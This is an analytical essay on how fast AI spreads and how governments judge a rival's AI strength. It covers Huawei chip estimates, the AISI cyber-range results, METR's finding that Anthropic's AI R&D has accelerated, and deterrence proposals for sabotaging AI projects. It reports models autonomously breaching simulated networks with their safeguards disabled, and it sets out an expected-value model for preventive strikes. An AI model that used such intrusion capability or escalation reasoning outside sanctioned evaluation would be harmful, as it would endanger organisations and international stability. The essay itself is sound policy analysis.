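Besides safety review, fielding requires customers to change how they work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that human and organizational change will limit the pace of AI's effects more than progress in capabilities will. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. Their example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by two of them published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that adoption lags far behind invention in fields where mistakes are dangerous, partly for good safety reasons.

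The opposing view is that sufficiently capable AI will overcome such obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues attribute this view to many heads of AI companies, some of whom predict a century of progress within a few years, and to some of the industry's strongest critics. Aschenbrenner, for example, writes that hundreds of millions of copies of a human-level AI could do AI research and fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year. METR, an independent evaluation group, has found signs of a smaller speed-up of this kind at the AI company Anthropic.

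Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, four for discovery and six for trials. If AI makes discovery 100 times faster, the total falls only to 6.04 years. Any large further gain has to come from shortening the trials. On the fast view, AI will do that too, for instance by predicting side effects well enough to replace some testing. Kapoor and colleagues also want faster testing, but they think regulators and hospitals will have to change their procedures first, and that this will be slow.

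They also doubt that AI is close to automating research. They describe a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers written by AI agents. This is useful evidence about the models they tested, but models are improving so fast that it may soon be out of date. It also has little bearing on work that is easy to check, such as much of programming and mathematics.

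During the war, organizations that had done the same thing for decades changed within months once the government paid them to and, in the case of carmakers, banned production of civilian cars. A forecast based on how slowly hospitals adopted earlier technologies could therefore be badly wrong in an emergency. But money did not remove every delay. In 1943 the US Army still needed a year to train a division, despite having nearly unlimited money.

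Most organizations adopting AI in 2026 are under much less pressure than Chrysler or the Army was. Individuals are adopting it faster. Stewart reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, but asking a chatbot for help every day requires far less change than rebuilding a hospital's procedures around one.

Some industries may also be able to avoid the slowest kind of adoption. American firms made most of their large weapons in new plants, and companies founded around AI could similarly grow without having to change an older firm's habits. But a new drug company would still have to wait for clinical trials, and a new data center company for electrical transformers.

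## Judging a rival's AI potential

Germany underestimated the Soviet military and industrial base and assumed that factories in the Urals would contribute too late to affect the war. Japan expected more time to fortify the Pacific than it got, and its leaders went to war despite having sound studies of American industry. A government judging a rival's AI potential could likewise be wrong about how large it is or how soon it will matter, or could disregard a good estimate.

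### How many chips China makes

Most public estimates of China's AI base are estimates of how many Ascend chips Huawei makes, and those for 2025 differed by a factor of five.

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, a senior official at the US Commerce Department, put Huawei's capacity for the year at 200,000 Ascend chips or fewer, according to Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*. That spring the Wall Street Journal had reported that Huawei would deliver more than 800,000. TrendForce compared that figure with an earlier estimate of 200,000 by Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. The research firm SemiAnalysis projected 805,000, The Decoder reported. It based this on the factory capacity of SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and on Huawei's stockpile of dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) made by TSMC in Taiwan.

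According to The Wire China, Nvidia gave the US government the highest figure, 1 million. Nvidia had an interest in a high number, because a strong Chinese competitor would make the export controls on Nvidia's chips look pointless. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, cites people familiar with Huawei's plans who expected 300,000 to 400,000.

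McGuire calculates that 800,000 Ascend chips would have given Huawei about 5 per cent of the computing power that Nvidia produced in 2025. The last column scales the other estimates from that figure.

| Estimate for 2025 | Basis | Ascend chips | Per cent of Nvidia's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | Government assessment | 200,000 or fewer | 1 |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans | Production targets | 300,000–400,000 | 2–3 |
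| Wall Street Journal | Expected deliveries | Over 800,000 | 5 |
| SemiAnalysis | Factory capacity and stockpiled dies | 805,000 | 5 |
| Nvidia | Report to the government | 1 million | 6 |
| Epoch AI, looking back in 2026 | Model of production and supply | 800,000 | 5 |

Some of these estimates probably measure different things. Huawei's best chip in 2025, the 910C, contains two dies. SemiAnalysis estimated that the company had stockpiled more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC, enough for about 1.45 million chips. Kessler spoke of production capacity. If he meant what Chinese factories could make by themselves, he may have been roughly right even though Huawei had four times as many chips to sell.

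Finished chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the dies and feeds them data. The United States restricted its export to China in December 2024. McGuire reports that SemiAnalysis expected a shortage of this memory to limit Huawei to 200,000–300,000 finished chips in 2025, far fewer than the 805,000 in The Decoder's account. The lower figure may leave out memory that Huawei had already stockpiled.

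Later evidence supports the higher estimates. Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2025 output at 800,000 chips and finds that Chinese firms had bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign memory before the controls took effect. A teardown of a 910C found dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Epoch's output figure is a modelled estimate, but if it is right, Huawei could supply about four times as many chips as the Commerce Department's number suggested.

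This is a documented error about size, or at least about definition, but it had little effect on the comparison with the United States. McGuire used 800,000 as a deliberately aggressive assumption and called it double the highest public estimates, but two estimates above 800,000 were already public. His conclusion that Huawei was far behind still held, because Nvidia made 4.5 million chips that year and its best ones were about five times as powerful. German intelligence had much less room for error, because the two economies were close in size.

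McGuire's middle estimate for 2026 is 1 million Ascend chips, and his high estimate is 2 million. Epoch estimates 1.5 million, the same number that Huawei expects, according to the Wall Street Journal. The two figures are not fully independent, because Epoch relies partly on press reports of Huawei's plans. Bloomberg's figure of 600,000, cited in IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, covers only the 910C.

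Epoch converts all these chips into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Huawei's 2026 output comes to 880,000 H100 equivalents and Nvidia's to 23 million. Huawei's output is therefore just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or 6 per cent at the upper end of Epoch's margin of error.

Huawei's output, even if counted accurately, is only part of the compute China can use. Another Chinese firm, Cambricon, aims to make 500,000 chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Chinese companies also smuggle in foreign chips and legally rent American ones through cloud services. Nvidia's output likewise understates American compute, since Google designs its own chips and holds about a quarter of the world's AI computing power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the United States hosted around 75 per cent of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025. Compute also does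 not determine how good a country's models are, partly because Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, though Reuters reported in November 2026 that insiders disagree about how much this has helped.

### Whether China could surprise its rivals as the Soviet Union did

An analyst who looked only at Soviet tank output in 1940 would not have foreseen its ninefold rise over the next two years. Chinese production of high-bandwidth memory may grow nearly as fast. Epoch cites a forecast that CXMT, the largest Chinese memory maker, will increase the number of wafers it starts each month for this memory from 5,000 at the end of 2025 to 100,000 at the end of 2028.

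But Nvidia is growing too. In Epoch's optimistic scenario for 2030, China starts 18 times as many of these wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s, still less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Chinese factories can't buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, and Epoch doubts that China will make its own before 2030.

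This makes China's chip output easier to bound than Soviet tank output was, but the bound depends on American policy. McGuire considers a case in which Nvidia exports 3 million H200 chips to China in 2026. The H200 has about the same processing power as the H100, so those exports would provide 3.4 times as much compute as all the Ascend chips Epoch expects Huawei to make that year.

### Electricity

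A chip with no power supply is latent power at best. The smaller of two quantities limits a country's usable compute:

usable compute = the smaller of (compute of the chips it has) and (compute it has the electricity to run)

Electricity often limits AI buildouts in the United States. OpenAI's data center in Abilene needed more than 200 megawatts for about 100,000 of Nvidia's chips, or roughly 2 kilowatts each. At that rate, the 5.9 million chips Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2026 would need about 12 gigawatts, the output of around a dozen nuclear power stations.

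China, by contrast, is short of chips rather than electricity. McGuire judges that it equals or surpasses the United States in electricity generation, and the House Select Committee on China (2025) quotes SemiAnalysis: "China has no power constraints, just silicon constraints." With electricity to spare, Chinese companies can use less efficient chips. An average Huawei Ascend chip made in 2026 has less than a sixth of the processing power of an average Nvidia chip. If both chips drew the same amount of electricity, Ascend chips would need more than six times as much to do the same work.

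Chip counts therefore give a fair idea of how much compute China has now but probably understate how fast it could add more. If imports or better factories eased its chip shortage, China could put the new chips to work quickly, while extra chips in the United States might have to wait for a grid connection.

### How soon an estimate goes out of date

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can break into simulated company networks. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model averaged 16 steps.

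AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. It had stronger defences than "The Last Ones", and AISI left no deliberate way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reported that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the test "to hold for a lot longer".

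The results exaggerate what an ordinary user could do to a well-guarded company, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no defenders were responding, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. They are still striking evidence of how quickly an assessment can become outdated. An assessment based on GPT-5.6 Sol would have rated Zero Energy as secure, and it would have been wrong as soon as the next generation of models arrived.

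AISI's forecasts have also proved too low. AISI measures the length of cybersecurity task, in human working time, that a model can reliably finish by itself. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Newer models have since exceeded the revised trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over two years, the length would grow 8-fold at the November rate and 34-fold at the February rate. At the February rate, it would have doubled while AISI was building Zero Energy.

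A government also has to judge how far its rivals trail the leaders. In AISI's 2025 tests, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were 6 to 10 months behind the best models at cyber tasks. AISI has since found smaller gaps. If a gap of 6 to 10 months applied to the attack Claude completed in April 2026, open-weight models could match it sometime between October 2026 and February 2027. AISI warns that its measured gaps may not apply to the most recent jumps in ability.

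Analysts can predict a rival's chip output earlier than its models' ability. Tom's Hardware reports a JP Morgan estimate that Huawei's chips take about eight months to go from wafer start to finished product, compared with about three months at TSMC. An analyst who knows how many wafers SMIC starts in a given month can therefore roughly estimate Huawei's output eight months later.

Timing errors about AI are therefore common and well documented, but the clearest cases come from evaluators and forecasters. No government is publicly known to have made a disastrous decision because it misjudged when a rival's AI would matter.

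### What outsiders can see

The most informative outside study of an AI developer shows how much stays hidden. Staff from METR, an evaluation group, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026, interviewing researchers and viewing internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was confidential and could speed up other developers.

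The public part of the case rests mainly on an index that combines scores from many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on the index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. The redacted material included the estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts that a rival's intelligence service would most want.

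METR was confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in training compute. A rival who tracked only Anthropic's chips would probably have missed it.

Outsiders could still infer something about Anthropic's productivity from what it published. The company had announced that its staff were merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From that figure alone, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, estimated that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. He had to assume that the new code was as good as the old, and some of his colleagues disagreed with him.

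Public models were a poor guide to the pace of AI progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that someone who looked only at released models could believe it had not changed, apart from one jump. The acceleration became clear only with the scores of models Anthropic had kept for its own use. He also notes that METR's team had not expected to find much.

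Company statements can mislead without being false. In a public document in August 2026, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

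| Evidence | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Buildings, substations and cooling equipment, and so a site's rough power capacity | Which chips are inside and what they are running |
| Trade data | Declared imports of chips, memory and chipmaking tools | Smuggling, use of old stockpiles, and compute rented abroad |
| Company filings | Spending, revenue and selected figures on AI use | Unreleased models and research methods |
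| Chip teardowns | Who made the dies and memory | How many such chips exist |
| Evaluators inside a company | Internal test scores and the views of its researchers | Anything the company declines to show |

Even evaluators inside a company may be unable to check how it uses its compute. Anthropic withdrew a planned check of how it split its compute between improving capabilities and safety work before METR had reached a conclusion. That split is important for judging a rival because a company can move chips from serving customers to research without any change visible in satellite photographs.

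Outsiders can therefore measure an AI rival's physical base fairly well, and its rate of research progress badly.

### An estimate that leaders may have set aside

On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. The chip has over six times the processing power of the best chip Nvidia could previously sell there. McGuire writes that officials acted partly because they worried that Huawei was becoming a viable competitor, which would make the export controls less useful.

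The House Select Committee on China disputed this in a letter to Lutnick. It granted that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system beat Nvidia's comparable server but pointed out that Huawei's system used more than five times as many chips. The committee argued that China remained far behind in total compute.

Only six months earlier, Lutnick's own department had estimated Huawei's output at no more than 200,000 chips. The decision is therefore the best candidate for a case in which leaders set aside an AI estimate, but the case is weak. The department's number was probably too low, and Kessler had warned Congress not to take too much comfort from it. Nvidia had also given the government a much higher figure. Officials may have believed Nvidia, or they may have wanted the sales for commercial or diplomatic reasons and used Huawei as a justification. The public record doesn't show which. No AI decision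 comparable to Japan's decision for war has come to light.

### Closing windows

The belief in a closing window appears often in writing about AI. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say that democracies have "a narrow window to pull ahead" in building data centers. Acting on their argument would not require attacking anyone.

A more dangerous version starts from the idea that AI will soon do most AI research. If so, a country with a small lead might quickly get too far ahead for anyone to catch up, and its rivals would have to stop it before then. METR's findings make this easier to believe. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts AI fully capable of improving itself less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit bottlenecks.

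In March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy* proposed a form of deterrence based on this fear. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argued that any state trying to gain overwhelming power through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. A rival could begin with spying and covert tampering, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centers as a last resort. Knowing this, no state would try. To keep deterrence stable, they proposed that governments make the steps of escalation clear, build large data centers far from cities, and allow some inspection.

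Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned the nuclear analogy that month. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, while sabotaging an AI project means striking before the other side has harmed anyone, which is closer to preventive war.

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a state unable to tell how far its rival has got may strike a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that deterrence has never needed perfect information and that spies can learn a lot from a large project with many staff. METR's experience supports Arnold on the main point, since even invited evaluators with internal data could only estimate the new pace at roughly 1.3 to 3 times the old one. It also partly supports Hendrycks and Khoja, because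 people with good access did notice the acceleration.

A simple comparison shows when a state would want to strike early. Suppose that:

- q is the chance that the rival's project will become a decisive threat.
- L is the loss if it does.
- C is the cost of sabotage, including retaliation.
- s₁ is the chance that sabotage works now, and s₂ the chance that it works later, once the state knows whether the project is dangerous.

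Striking now is worth s₁qL − C. Waiting is worth q(s₂L − C), because a state that waits carries out the sabotage, and incurs C, only if the threat turns out to be real.

If L is 100, C is 10, q is 20 per cent and s₁ is 60 per cent, striking now is worth 2. If sabotage would still have a 50 per cent chance of working later, waiting is worth 8, so the state should wait. If the rival is hardening its data centers and the later chance is only 10 per cent, waiting is worth nothing, so the state should strike now.

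In this example, a better estimate could push the decision either way. If q were actually 10 per cent, striking now would be worth −4, and a government that had feared 20 per cent would be less inclined to strike once it learned this. Learning that q was 40 per cent would make it more inclined to strike. Being able to wait safely matters as much as the estimate. AI that breaks into networks cheaply could also lower C, though defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses first.

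Better estimates of chip output could reassure American officials but alarm Chinese ones. Epoch's figures show that Huawei produces less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia, which would ease an American official's fear that Huawei was catching up. A Chinese official would learn from the same figures that China is far behind and that Nvidia's lead per chip is about to grow from roughly 7-fold to 17.5-fold.

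Even the direction of the trend depends on what one counts. Huawei's compute is just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 if stockpiled, smuggled and slower memory is included. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, it is about 0.5 per cent in 2026 and 1 per cent in 2028. Comparing the 4 per cent with the 1 per cent would suggest that China's share is falling, while using the narrower measure for both years shows it doubling. The second comparison is sounder because it counts the same thing in both years, but a leader who already wanted to act could easily choose the first.

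Japanese leaders had a good forecast of American production but went to war anyway, because they thought both waiting and making peace would leave them worse off. Chinese leaders who expected the United States to use a lasting AI lead against them would be in a similar position, and a more accurate count of American chips would only confirm how far behind they were. To hold back, they would also need some reason to believe they could tolerate being behind, such as continued access to advanced AI or credible limits on its military use.
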